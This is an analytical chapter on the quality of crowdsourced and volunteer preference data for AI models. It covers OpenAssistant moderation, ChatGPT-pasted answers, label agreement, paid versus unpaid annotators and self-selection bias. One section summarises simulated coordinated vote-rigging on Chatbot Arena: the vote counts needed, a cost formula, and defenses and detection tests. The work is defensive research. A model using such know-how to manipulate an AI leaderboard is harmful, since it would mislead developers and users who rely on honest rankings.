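OpenAssistant's volunteers did much of the moderation. If several of them marked a reply as spam, such as an advertisement, the site removed it automatically. If they marked a reply as containing hate speech, sexual content or someone's personal details, a human moderator reviewed it. Volunteers could also report a message directly to the moderators, who could delete it or everything its author had written.

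Requiring several spam marks protects authors from a single hostile reviewer. Counting marks is a less reliable way to identify hate speech, because the guidelines defined it as prejudice against a group legally protected in Germany, the UK, the US or the volunteer's own country. Reviewers in different countries could follow this rule correctly and still disagree.

The moderators were also volunteers, and there were far fewer of them than contributors. To help them decide where to look, the site gave them a private leaderboard, the Trollboard, which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes their messages had received. Kilcher and colleagues call it effective but don't report how many troublemakers it exposed. If it counted totals, honest volunteers could also rank high just by writing a lot of messages. Moderators still decided whether to remove anyone's work.

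Kilcher and colleagues used Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity and five related qualities, to check the results of moderation. They ran it on 74,781 messages in English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian, leaving out unfinished conversation trees because their messages might still be deleted.

| Average Detoxify score | 3,422 deleted messages | 71,359 retained messages |
|---|---|---|
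| Toxicity | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Obscenity | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Threats | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Insults | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Attacks on an identity | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Sexually explicit content | 1.4% | 0.2% |

Kilcher and colleagues conclude that moderation was effective, but the toxicity scores show only that deleted messages were more toxic on average, and even those had low scores. They suggest that some messages were deleted for factual errors or poor grammar. Deleting a message also required deleting every reply below it. Average scores can't distinguish these deletions from mistaken ones.

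Readers also can't tell from the averages how much toxic text remained. There were about 21 retained messages for every deleted one. If each score were the probability that a message was toxic, about 158 of the deleted messages and 705 of the retained ones would be toxic, so moderation would have caught less than a fifth of the toxic messages. This estimate may be far too pessimistic, because tiny scores for harmless messages add up over 71,359 retained messages. People would have to read a random sample of the retained messages to find out. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe content may remain in the dataset.

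### Text pasted from a chatbot

ChatGPT was already in wide use when OpenAssistant collected its data. Volunteers earned extra points for writing assistant replies, and ChatGPT could write one in seconds. A model trained on pasted replies would learn to imitate ChatGPT, including its mistakes, while its developers believed they were training it on human writing.

OpenAssistant told volunteers in its guidelines not to paste text from ChatGPT or other sources "without editing". Moderators banned users they caught doing this and deleted their contributions. The team also searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model" and removed the messages that contained them. Volunteers' down-votes helped filter out bland replies that a chatbot might have written.

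Among people who paste AI text, the phrase search catches only those who don't read it first. It could also catch honest volunteers. The guidelines told them to warn users, on subjects such as medicine and law, that the assistant was a language model and could be wrong, and a volunteer who did so might easily have written a banned phrase. Kilcher and colleagues admit that their methods could not remove all ChatGPT text and that the dataset may need more filtering, but they don't estimate how much is left.

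Most later findings on this problem concern paid workers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 Americans to answer a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and recorded their typing and pasting. Participants were suspected of using AI if they had copied a question and pasted in outside text, had pasted an answer to every open question, or had admitted using AI. This test flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site popular with academics, and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Both groups took the same survey for the same pay.

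These figures are estimates, since Xu and Malkin could not independently check who had used AI. The Mechanical Turk figure may also partly reflect other kinds of cheating. About 41% of participants there had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person. Even so, the gap is much too large to be chance, and suggests that the choice of recruitment site matters a great deal.

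Xu and Malkin also tried to prevent AI use. They asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use it and detected no cases, but they had detected only four among the 50 people they hadn't asked. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting for 51 people. Suspected AI use fell to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of participants now gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Apparently, some people who would have pasted a fluent answer typed a useless one instead.

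AI-written answers are a particular problem for projects that recruit people from many backgrounds to get a range of views, because they would remove much of that variety. When Xu and Malkin asked how drone operators should handle people's data, the suspected AI answers were longer and covered more themes than the others, but were more alike. About 30% of the other participants wanted their data deleted, compared with 11% of suspected AI users.

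Researchers who collect written answers from crowdworkers know that some paste in AI text, but they have no reliable solution. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of these 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. The true share of affected studies could be higher, since many researchers may have missed AI-written answers, or lower, since people worried about the problem were more likely to take the survey. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

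The signs that researchers look for are also unreliable. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, 28 counted unusually fast answers as evidence. But Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. This difference was not statistically significant. Only five of the 44 used automatic detectors. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell human answers from AI-assisted ones in crowdsourced text.

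More recent tests support this conclusion. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) had language models answer three real surveys and compared the results with people's answers. Existing detectors easily recognized simple AI use, but they did little better than guessing when an AI agent imitated one particular respondent throughout a survey. Combining several clues from the respondent's behavior raised the average detection score by 0.14, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, someone can instruct an agent to avoid any one of these clues.

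AI use is even harder to detect in a comparison, because the participant writes nothing. Someone can ask a chatbot which of two answers is better and click on its choice, and a reward model trained on such clicks would learn the chatbot's preferences instead of people's. The closest evidence comes from Xu and Malkin's multiple-choice questions, where suspected AI users gave noticeably different opinions from other people. For instance, they were more comfortable with drones filming them in a bedroom. Xu and Malkin couldn't tell whether a chatbot had chosen these answers or people had clicked without reading.

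None of these studies measured AI use among volunteers or Arena voters. Volunteers could use AI much less than Mechanical Turk workers do, because they don't earn more by working faster and may care about the dataset. But those who want points or a high place on a leaderboard still have a reason to cheat.

### Coordinated voting on Arena

A high rank on Arena is good publicity, so a company's supporters and rivals have a reason to vote dishonestly. Hiding the models' names makes this harder. Two teams studied whether a determined group could still change the ranking. Both warned Arena's operators in 2024 and ran simulations on about 1.7 million past votes, so they did not affect the real ranking.

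*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) found that roughly a thousand votes could change a model's rank, though the number depended on the model. Raising the fifth-ranked model to fourth took 322 votes, and raising it to first took 3,127. A model near the bottom could climb four places with 381 votes, because low-ranked models had usually received fewer votes.

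Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested another strategy that improved a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. They counted every comparison, while Huang and colleagues left out the many in which their simulated attacker did not vote for or against the chosen model, so the difference between the two strategies is larger than the difference in their reported vote counts. When Min and colleagues added as many as 100,000 honest votes, the promoted model lost only about one place on average.

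A change of one place often means little, since neighboring models may be almost equally good. A rise from fifth to first is more serious. The simulations show that the ranking method is easy to influence, but they don't show that anyone has manipulated it. Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempts, although a careful group might go unnoticed.

Arena also had defenses that the simulated attackers did not have to overcome. It already used a commercial service to block automated visitors, limited how much each visitor could do, and looked for suspicious voters. Huang and colleagues worked with Arena's developers to strengthen these protections, and reported that the site was adding logins and reCAPTCHA.

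Huang and colleagues judge such defenses by how much they add to the cost of an attack:

Cost = (N/m, rounded up) × a + N × c + d

*N* is the number of actions the attacker needs, such as sending prompts or voting, and *m* is the number one account may perform. Each account costs *a*, each action costs *c*, and preparation costs *d*. Without defenses, one free account is enough and only *d* matters, which they estimated at $440. Logins raise *a*, usage limits lower *m*, and CAPTCHAs raise *c*.

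These defenses work best together. In the simulation, lifting the fifth-ranked model to first took about 206,000 prompts, most of which led to no vote. With a limit of 100 prompts per account, the attacker would need about 2,060 accounts. Getting that many is difficult if each account requires its own phone number, but not if anyone can open one for free. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no defense would stop an attacker rich enough to hire large numbers of real people.

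### Suspicious votes and unusual tastes

Huang and colleagues also proposed a statistical test for suspicious voters. From past votes, it estimates how likely an ordinary user would be to make each of a person's choices, and multiplies these probabilities to get L, the likelihood of the whole record. It then calculates

T = −2 ln(L)

so a more surprising record has a higher T. The test compares this value with those of many simulated ordinary voters, and flags the person if fewer than 1% of them score as high. In the simulations, it caught crude attackers but missed those who took care to resemble ordinary voters.

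By design, the test also flags about 1% of honest people, or 10,000 out of a million. It assumes that honest users like similar models, so the people it flags would tend to be those with unusual preferences. Someone who writes in a language that the leading models handle badly, or who dislikes the long answers that most voters favor, could look like an attacker. Galaxy Zoo's weighting has the same weakness.

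Min and colleagues tried filtering votes instead of voters. Their filter discards a vote for the weaker model if past results gave the stronger one more than a certain chance of winning. With this limit set at 70%, the strictest they tried, their best strategies still gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten with the loosest. The strict setting would also distort an honest ranking. If one model really wins 75% of its comparisons with another, the filter throws out the other 25% of votes, and the stronger model appears to win every time.

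### What open entry costs

An open project saves on wages but has to do more checking. Most of the tasks in a full OpenAssistant tree were reviews, and the effort of moderation was one reason the project closed. Volunteers did most of this work, but looking for spam left them less time to write or rank answers.

Xu and Malkin's results from Mechanical Turk show that paid workers' answers still need checking. But paying people lets a project choose whom it hires and keep working with those it trusts. One researcher told Velutharambath and colleagues that they now prefer a small in-house group whose answers they can check regularly. This may well produce cleaner data, but it also brings back the narrow pool of annotators that open projects were meant to replace.

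Logins and identity checks also make a project less open. Most honest users can provide a phone number at no extra cost, but requiring one excludes people who don't have one or don't want to share it. Huang and colleagues warn that people may use Arena differently once they are no longer anonymous. Someone who would ask an anonymous site about an embarrassing illness or a visa problem might not ask if the question were linked to their phone number. The site would then collect fewer comparisons on the subjects where people most need a careful answer. Recording keystrokes, which Xu and Malkin recommend for detecting pasted text, raises a similar privacy problem, although they told their participants about the recording in advance.

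Publishing vote data can also help attackers manipulate a leaderboard. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025 states that anyone can use its public code and data to audit the leaderboard. But in Min and colleagues' most realistic simulation, attackers who had the past votes raised a model by five places on average, compared with three for those who had only the public scores. Huang and colleagues instead tested publishing slightly altered scores, so that attackers who relied on them could be detected. Larger alterations exposed more attackers but also put more models in the wrong order for everyone else.

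## Whether volunteers' labels are as good as paid ones

Even if a project kept out every cheat, its honest volunteers might produce worse labels than paid annotators, because nobody checks their qualifications and no employer can make them redo careless work. But paid annotators who earn a fixed sum per task have a reason to rush, while volunteers can stop when they lose interest.

Label quality can mean several things. One is how often contributors make the same choice as an expert who has checked the facts. Another is consistency, or how often contributors agree with each other. Developers may care most about how well a model performs after training on the labels.

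These measures can conflict. If every contributor picks the more readable explanation of how vaccines work and misses a subtle mistake in it, their labels are perfectly consistent, but an immunologist would disagree with all of them. A model trained on their choices might learn to write more clearly but also learn the mistake.

### Disagreement that isn't error

Two careful people can prefer different answers without either being wrong. If an assistant is asked about a bad poem, for example, one person may prefer a kind answer and the other a frank one. On such questions, people with similar values will agree with each other more often than a varied group will, even if they take no more care.

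Researchers often measure consistency with a statistic called kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of items on which people agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. OpenAI's labelers agreed about 73% of the time. If they would agree 50% of the time by chance, their kappa would be 0.46.

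Zhao and colleagues tested how much careful people agree on open questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" Four computer science undergraduates compared answers from four language models on five qualities, including reasoning and writing style. The students had clear guidelines and unlimited time, and could ask the researchers for help. But the highest of the 20 kappas, which measure agreement beyond chance, was about 0.27, and five were below zero. A site therefore can't identify careless voters on such questions just by looking for disagreement. Zhao and colleagues also argue that these votes are not just noise, because if two models answer most real questions about equally well, a ranking should show that.

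Paid annotators also disagree. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia hired about 1,000 Americans through Scale AI to rate answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. At first, their kappa for helpfulness was only 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after Nvidia clarified its guidelines and Scale AI tightened quality control, and to 0.791 after a final round of filtering. This version of kappa counts large differences more heavily than small ones, so it isn't directly comparable with the undergraduates' scores.

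Part of this improvement came from discarding ratings that disagreed. Up to five people rated each answer, but Nvidia kept only the three ratings closest to each other. If five people gave an answer 4, 4, 3, 1 and 0, Nvidia would keep 4, 4 and 3. The vendor also removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and Nvidia dropped answers on which the remaining ratings were still far apart. Together, these steps removed about half of all annotations. This filtering would raise kappa even if nobody's judgment had improved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that differences can come from personal preference as well as from misunderstanding the task.

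### An experiment with planet hunters

A fair comparison of paid and unpaid work needs a task that both groups do and an answer key. *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) used Planet Hunters, which had both. Planet Hunters volunteers look for planets around distant stars using brightness measurements from the Kepler space telescope. A planet that passes in front of its star blocks some of the light, causing a dip in the brightness graph. Random variation can easily hide the dip, since Jupiter would dim the sun by about 1% and Earth by only 0.01%.

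The researchers chose 1,000 graphs that volunteers had already examined. The Planet Hunters team had added artificial dips to 250 of them, so the researchers knew the right answers. They then hired people on Mechanical Turk to draw boxes around any dips, and randomly assigned each worker to be paid per box, per graph or per minute.

Mao and colleagues first set the rates so that someone who worked like a volunteer would earn $4.80 an hour. But paid workers were faster, and those paid per box drew so many boxes that they averaged almost $11 an hour. The researchers then lowered the rates for the main experiment, in which 356 workers examined more than 17,000 graphs. Average pay there ranged from $4.80 to $5.58 an hour.

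| Group | Share of boxes that were right | Share of dips found | Seconds per graph | Median session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 65.6% | 51.8% | About 50 | Not reported |
| Paid per box | 63.5% | 48.5% | 28 | 9 minutes |
| Paid per graph | 66.0% | 45.4% | 21 | 15 minutes |
| Paid per minute | 71.3% | 49.7% | 35 | 18 minutes |

Volunteers found the largest share of dips, but workers paid per minute found almost as many and made fewer false claims. The differences between kinds of pay were as large as those between volunteers and paid workers. People paid per graph were the fastest and missed the most dips. People paid per box drew about 1.9 boxes per graph, compared with 1.25 for volunteers, and made the most false claims.

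The volunteers' accuracy also fell less as the task became harder. On the easiest graphs, their boxes were wrong more often than those of workers paid per graph or per minute. On the hardest graphs, their boxes were right more often than those of workers paid per box or per graph. This may be because Planet Hunters attracts both one-time visitors and keen amateur astronomers, some of whom write their own analysis software. The one-time visitors might make mistakes on easy graphs, while the enthusiasts do well on hard ones.

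The speeds are less informative, because the volunteers' version of the site asked registered users extra questions. Mao and colleagues don't report how long volunteers stayed, so the experiment can't show whether paid or unpaid people stop sooner. Many of the paid workers stopped because they were interrupted or reached the limit of one hour or 200 graphs. A surprising number stopped because they doubted the quality of their own work. Unlike volunteers, workers on Mechanical Turk can have their work rejected by clients, which lowers their approval rate and can shut them out of other jobs.

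The researchers did not randomly assign people to volunteer or work for pay, and the two groups used different tutorials and drawing tools. The experiment therefore shows that volunteers can match paid workers, but not what would happen if a project stopped paying the same people. The task also had a right answer, so the experiment is better evidence about whether volunteers will spot a false date in an assistant's answer than about whether they will choose well between two acceptable pieces of advice.

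### Arena's voters and the experts

In early 2024, Arena's founders compared their voters' judgments with those of experts. *Chatbot Arena* reports that the founders drew 160 past comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13B, and 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts, who were graduate students at Berkeley, judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. They checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per comparison.

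| | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voters agree with first expert | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voters agree with second expert | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Experts agree with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate among voters | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| Its win rate with first expert | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| Its win rate with second expert | 86.9% | 89.4% |

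In the comparisons with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the second expert agreed with the voters more often than with the other expert. In the comparisons with Llama-2-13B, the experts agreed with each other much more often than with the voters. *Chatbot Arena* attributes the experts' disagreements with each other mostly to questions without a right answer, and their additional disagreements with the voters mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. It concludes that the votes are of decent quality.

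This conclusion is too generous because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the comparisons, so people could often agree by chance. If ties were rare, someone who picked GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13B 81.2% of the time without reading either answer would have agreed with the first expert about 75% of the time, slightly more often than the real voters did. Both the voters and the experts clearly thought GPT-4-Turbo was the better model, which supports using many votes to rank models. But it is much weaker evidence that any one vote is right, which matters because a reward model learns from individual votes.

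### What careless votes do to a score

Some of the gap between voters and experts may come from people who click without reading. Suppose a share r of votes are random and the rest are sincere. If model A wins a share p of the sincere votes against model B, its share of all votes is

(1 − r)p + r/2

Suppose model A would win 64% of sincere votes against model B, a lead of 100 points on Arena's scale. If 20% of votes are random, A wins 0.8 × 64% + 0.2 × 50% = 61.2% of all votes, and its lead shrinks to about 79 points. A lead of 200 points would shrink to about 154.

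Random votes pull every win rate toward 50% but never past it. If they are equally common for all pairs of models, they bring the scores closer together without changing the order, provided that the site collects enough votes. With 20% random votes, Arena would need about 60% more votes to be equally sure that one model is ahead of another.

Applying the formula to the expert check also gives a rough estimate of the share of random votes. GPT-4-Turbo won less often among voters than among the experts. If random voting alone caused this gap, between 15% and 33% of votes would have to be random, depending on the expert and the opponent. The true share is probably lower, since some voters read carefully and still missed mistakes that the experts found with a search engine.

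Zhao and colleagues' test only appears to conflict with the claim that random votes don't change the order. In the test, 10% random votes moved two models five places, but in opposite directions. Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th, and Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st. With only 5% random votes, Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places. Chance produces this kind of movement when neighboring models have similar scores and few votes.

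Carelessness does more harm when it follows a pattern than when it is random. Someone who picks the longer answer without reading it gives extra wins to models that write at length, and more votes of the same kind won't cancel this out. Always clicking on the left, though, does little damage if the site places the models at random.

Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how each person's votes rank the models overall, since people who disagree about single answers often agree about which models are better. They also suggest asking voters to explain their choices, which would discourage careless clicking but make voting more work for careful voters.

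### How few votes can decide first place

A ranking can be fragile even without careless votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. Because trying every combination would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley–Terry model to confirm the change.

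In an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, votes for unexpected winners have the most influence. Each vote pulls a model's score up or down in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. If a strong model has a 95% chance of beating a weak one, a win pulls its score up by 0.05 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, so one careless vote for the weak model can offset 19 expected wins.

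Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes changed the leader from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the second-place version had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Removing three votes could change which models were in the top five.

| Ranking | Who or what decides each comparison | Removals needed to change first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Voters | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
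| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | A language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena | Voters | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | A language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench, a test with expert judges, was by far the most stable ranking of AI models. Huang, Shen and colleagues think its experts and carefully written questions are the likely reason. But MT-bench also compares only six models, and its top two were GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-v1, not two versions of the same model. It was still much more stable than Arena when a language model did the judging. Its questions and choice of models therefore probably matter more than who judged the answers.

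The basketball result is a useful check because the score decides who won each game, so voter error can't affect the data. Removing 17 of nearly 110,000 games still changed the top team. When two competitors are almost equal, a few results can decide which ranks first, however good the data is.

The method also uses hindsight to find the most damaging votes. Removing two votes at random from 57,477 would almost never change the leader, so the finding isn't evidence that most votes are bad. Huang, Shen and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are and sending specialized questions to people who can judge them.

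### Training on volunteers' data

Developers can also test labels by training models on them. *QLoRA* (2023), which introduced a method for fine-tuning large models on a single graphics card, trained versions of Meta's LLaMA on eight datasets. These included OpenAssistant's first release and HH-RLHF, which contains comparisons by the paid crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 project. The researchers trained the models to imitate the top-ranked answers from each dataset.

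GPT-4 then scored the models' answers to 80 prompts against ChatGPT's. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on OpenAssistant data reached 90.4% of ChatGPT's score, while the one trained on HH-RLHF reached 62.5%. Their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were much closer, at 46.4% and 44.6%. The original LLaMA, trained on neither dataset, scored 46.9%.

This result is strong evidence for the quality of the volunteers' writing but only weak evidence about their rankings. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote most of the answers that the model imitated, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers chose between answers from Anthropic's early models. A model can do better with OpenAssistant's data because the answers are better, even if the volunteers were no better at choosing among them. The datasets also differ in their prompts, languages and size. *QLoRA* found that how well a dataset suited the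 test mattered a great deal. FLAN v2, a collection of existing language tasks, gave the best MMLU scores but some of the worst chat scores.

OpenAssistant's 33-billion-parameter model, trained with RLHF, reached 94.9% of ChatGPT's score. *QLoRA*'s model of the same size, trained only to imitate top-ranked answers from the same dataset, reached 97.8%. The margins of error overlap, so there is no clear sign that RLHF made better use of the volunteers' rankings than imitation did.

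*HelpSteer2* provides a better test of preference data. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets, starting each model from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. They tested the models on RewardBench, which contains 2,985 pairs of answers. A model gets a pair right if it scores the better answer higher.

| Training data | Contributors | Overall | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
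|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Paid | 88.8% | 91.3% | 80.3% | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 79.1% | 91.3% | 59.2% | 76.0% | 89.9% |
| HH-RLHF | Paid | 73.9% | 94.4% | 54.6% | 81.2% | 65.6% |
| HelpSteer | Paid | 66.1% | 93.3% | 59.7% | 56.8% | 54.9% |

OpenAssistant, the volunteers' dataset, came second to HelpSteer2 and ahead of two other paid datasets. It matched HelpSteer2 on ordinary chat and nearly matched it on reasoning, but was far behind on safety and difficult chat. The gap between the best and worst of the paid datasets was almost 23 points, more than twice the gap between HelpSteer2 and OpenAssistant. Whether contributors were paid is evidently a poor guide to how useful their labels are.

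Nvidia used paid annotators for both HelpSteer datasets. One person rated each answer in the first, and at least three rated each answer in HelpSteer2. But Nvidia also used newer models to write HelpSteer2's answers and took most of its prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Better answers and more varied prompts could explain much of HelpSteer2's improvement over the first dataset.

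The same problem affects the comparison with OpenAssistant. HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs of answers, nearly all written by language models, with each answer scored on five qualities. OpenAssistant has rankings of answers mostly written by people. Wang and colleagues think the separate scores helped because they let a reward model learn that an answer can be long without being helpful. They were also testing their own dataset, so they had a stake in the result. On a set of older tests, reported separately, HelpSteer2 came last of the four with 66.5%, just behind OpenAssistant with 66.7%.

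To isolate the effect of pay, researchers would need to give volunteers and paid annotators the same pairs of answers and instructions. They could then train identical reward models on equal numbers of labels from each group. Without such a test, they can't tell how much of a dataset's success comes from its contributors and how much from its prompts and answers.

### Cleaning preference data

Developers can try to find bad labels after a dataset has been collected. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 ways of doing this on four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2. Each method picks out doubtful comparisons and either removes them or, in some versions, switches the preferred and rejected answers. Yeh and Li trained language models on the original and cleaned data, using direct preference optimization in their main tests, and scored the results with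 a separate reward model.

The most reliable method scored each comparison with six public reward models and removed it if more than half of them scored the rejected answer higher than the preferred one. In the main tests, this raised the average score on all four datasets, from 6.0 to 7.3 on HH-RLHF but only from 6.5 to 6.8 on HelpSteer2, which Nvidia had already filtered heavily. Using GPT-4o as the only judge worked less well, and removing the comparisons it flagged as doubtful from HelpSteer2 lowered the score to 5.7.

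Switching the answers usually worked worse than removing the comparison. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the comparisons marked by the same committee raised the score from 6.3 to 8.5, while switching them lowered it to 3.2. Yeh and Li read 50 of the comparisons that the committee had marked in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Neither answer to these prompts was worth learning from, so switching them didn't help. In other cases, the original label was right.

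These results suggest that paid data also contains many comparisons that do more harm than good. The study did not include OpenAssistant or Arena, so it can't show whether volunteers' data needs more cleaning. Yeh and Li also point out that preferences have no answer key, so they could measure whether a model scored better after cleaning, but not how many good labels they had thrown away.

On questions of taste, such cleaning can have the same weakness as Galaxy Zoo's weighting. The committee's reward models learned from earlier preference data, so they may mark a sincere but unusual preference as a mistake. Another reward model with similar training could then score the result as an improvement.

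## How self-selection skews the data

Volunteers choose to take part, so even careful and honest ones can give a misleading picture of what people want. People with unusual tastes may be more likely to join a project, or may do more of its work. Cleaning the data can't remove this bias, since every label may be a sincere judgment.

Self-selection misleads developers only when they generalize from volunteers to a wider population. They can count Arena's votes to learn what its voters like, but those votes are a less reliable guide to the preferences of everyone who will use an assistant, since most of those people have never voted.

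### From hearing of a project to staying with it

To contribute, a person has to hear of a project, be able to use it, care enough to start, and then keep going. Differences between groups at these steps multiply together. Suppose a project's organizers want judgments from a million younger people and a million older people. The following numbers are invented.

| | Younger people | Older people |
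|---|---|---|
| Hear of the project | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Have access and know a supported language | 18,000 | 6,000 |
| Start | 1,800 | 300 |
| Judgments, at 40 per younger and 20 per older person | 72,000 | 6,000 |

No single step favors younger people by more than two to one, yet they supply 92% of the judgments.

OpenAssistant lost people at each of these steps. Kilcher and colleagues say English dominates the dataset because news of the project spread first through the English-speaking open-source machine learning community. Spanish came second, largely because of publicity, and they thank the YouTuber Carlos Santana for promoting the site widely to Spanish speakers. His channel might explain much of why the dataset has so much more Spanish than Arabic, since the number of speakers can't.

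The site was open to everyone, but it suited some people better than others. The guidelines called for replies formatted in Markdown, a markup language that programmers use every day but most other people have never needed. Volunteers who wanted to change the guidelines were told to submit an edit or a suggestion on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

Volunteers also needed some enthusiasm for the cause to start contributing. Someone who distrusts chatbots has little reason to spend an evening improving one without pay, even if their employer or doctor will soon use one. They might disagree with enthusiasts about what makes a good answer, for example about how readily an assistant should send people to a human expert.

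A few of those who started did much of the work, though Kilcher and colleagues don't give a percentage. They expect these people's values and interests to be over-represented, and add that some users may have entered data with automated tools.

### Who answered OpenAssistant's survey

The people who answered OpenAssistant's survey had a median age of 26, and 89.1% identified as male. Respondents varied much more in education and knowledge of AI. Kilcher and colleagues conclude that the dataset is bound to reflect this group's perspectives.

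Only about 2% of contributors chose to answer the survey, so its results may not represent the volunteers as a whole. Suppose all the non-male respondents were women. If female volunteers were half as likely as male ones to answer, men would have made up about 80% of volunteers. If women were twice as likely to answer, the figure would be 94%. For the project to have had equal numbers of men and women, men would have to have been about eight times as likely to answer, which is hard to believe. The exact percentage is unreliable, but the volunteers were almost certainly mostly male.

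The median age is harder to judge because the organizers announced the survey on Discord, where younger volunteers may well have spent more time. Older volunteers may have contributed through the website without joining the chat.

An automatic analysis of the English messages found 33 topics, including cooking, biology, music and quantum physics. This is some evidence that the volunteers' interests were broad, but young men can ask about many subjects, and they would still be the ones deciding which answers were best. Kilcher and colleagues suggest basing some conversations on random Wikipedia pages, which would make the prompts more varied without changing who ranks the replies.

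### Why more votes don't remove the bias

It is tempting to think that a large enough number of votes will make up for a skewed group of voters. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why it usually won't. The difference between the average answer in a dataset and the average in the whole population is always

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that responds, and σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, which measures how much they differ. The remaining factor, ρ, is the correlation between whether people respond and what their answer is. It is zero if people on both sides of a question are equally likely to respond, and moves away from zero as one side becomes more likely to respond than the other. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however people entered the dataset, provided they answered truthfully.

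Suppose a million people use an assistant, and half of them want frank comments on their poems while half want kind ones. About 10.6% of those who want frankness vote, compared with 9.4% of the others. The site collects 53,000 votes for frankness and 47,000 for kindness, so it reports 53% instead of 50%. In the formula, f is 0.1, σ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.02:

0.02 × √(0.9/0.1) × 0.5 = 0.03

A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n. With σ = 0.5, an error of 0.03 corresponds to n ≈ 278, so these 100,000 votes are about as accurate as the answers of 278 people chosen at random. But anyone who treated the votes as a random sample would calculate a margin of error of about 0.3 points and feel sure that most people prefer frankness.

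Collecting more votes in the same way doesn't help. If the site doubled its publicity and the two turnouts rose to 21.2% and 18.8%, the result would still be 53%. The larger f would reduce the error, but ρ would rise from 0.02 to 0.03 and cancel the gain. If the site kept its original turnouts but had ten million users, it would collect a million votes, which would still be only as accurate as about 278 randomly sampled votes. The calculated margin of error, however, would shrink to 0.1 points. Meng calls this the big data paradox, because more data makes people more confident in a wrong result.

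Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. Using a large national survey and the actual results, he estimated that ρ for supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005, which means Trump's voters were very slightly less likely to take part and say they supported him. With the same correlation, the combined answers from polls of 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. The apparent margin of error would be 0.06 percentage points, but the real one would be about 5. In the survey itself, results also tended to fall further outside the usual margins in states with more voters, as the formula predicts.

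A sample that covers most of a population can be accurate despite some selection bias. Meng compares a self-reported dataset covering 80% of a population with a random survey of 1% of it that has a 60% response rate. The larger dataset would be at least as accurate even if its ρ were about 26 times that of the survey. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, similarly notes that a sample of 99% of people has almost no error even if the selection was somewhat biased, and warns that this gives people false confidence in datasets that are merely big. No project that collects preference data covers close to 80% of the people who use AI assistants.

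In the formula, the error also grows with disagreement. If everyone prefers the same answer, σ is zero and it doesn't matter who votes. If 90% agree, σ is 0.3, and it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when people are evenly divided. The correlation also depends on the question. Young men may be no more likely than anyone else to prefer a correct date to a wrong one, but their taste in jokes could be quite different. The same dataset can therefore represent people's preferences about accuracy well but their preferences about humor poorly.

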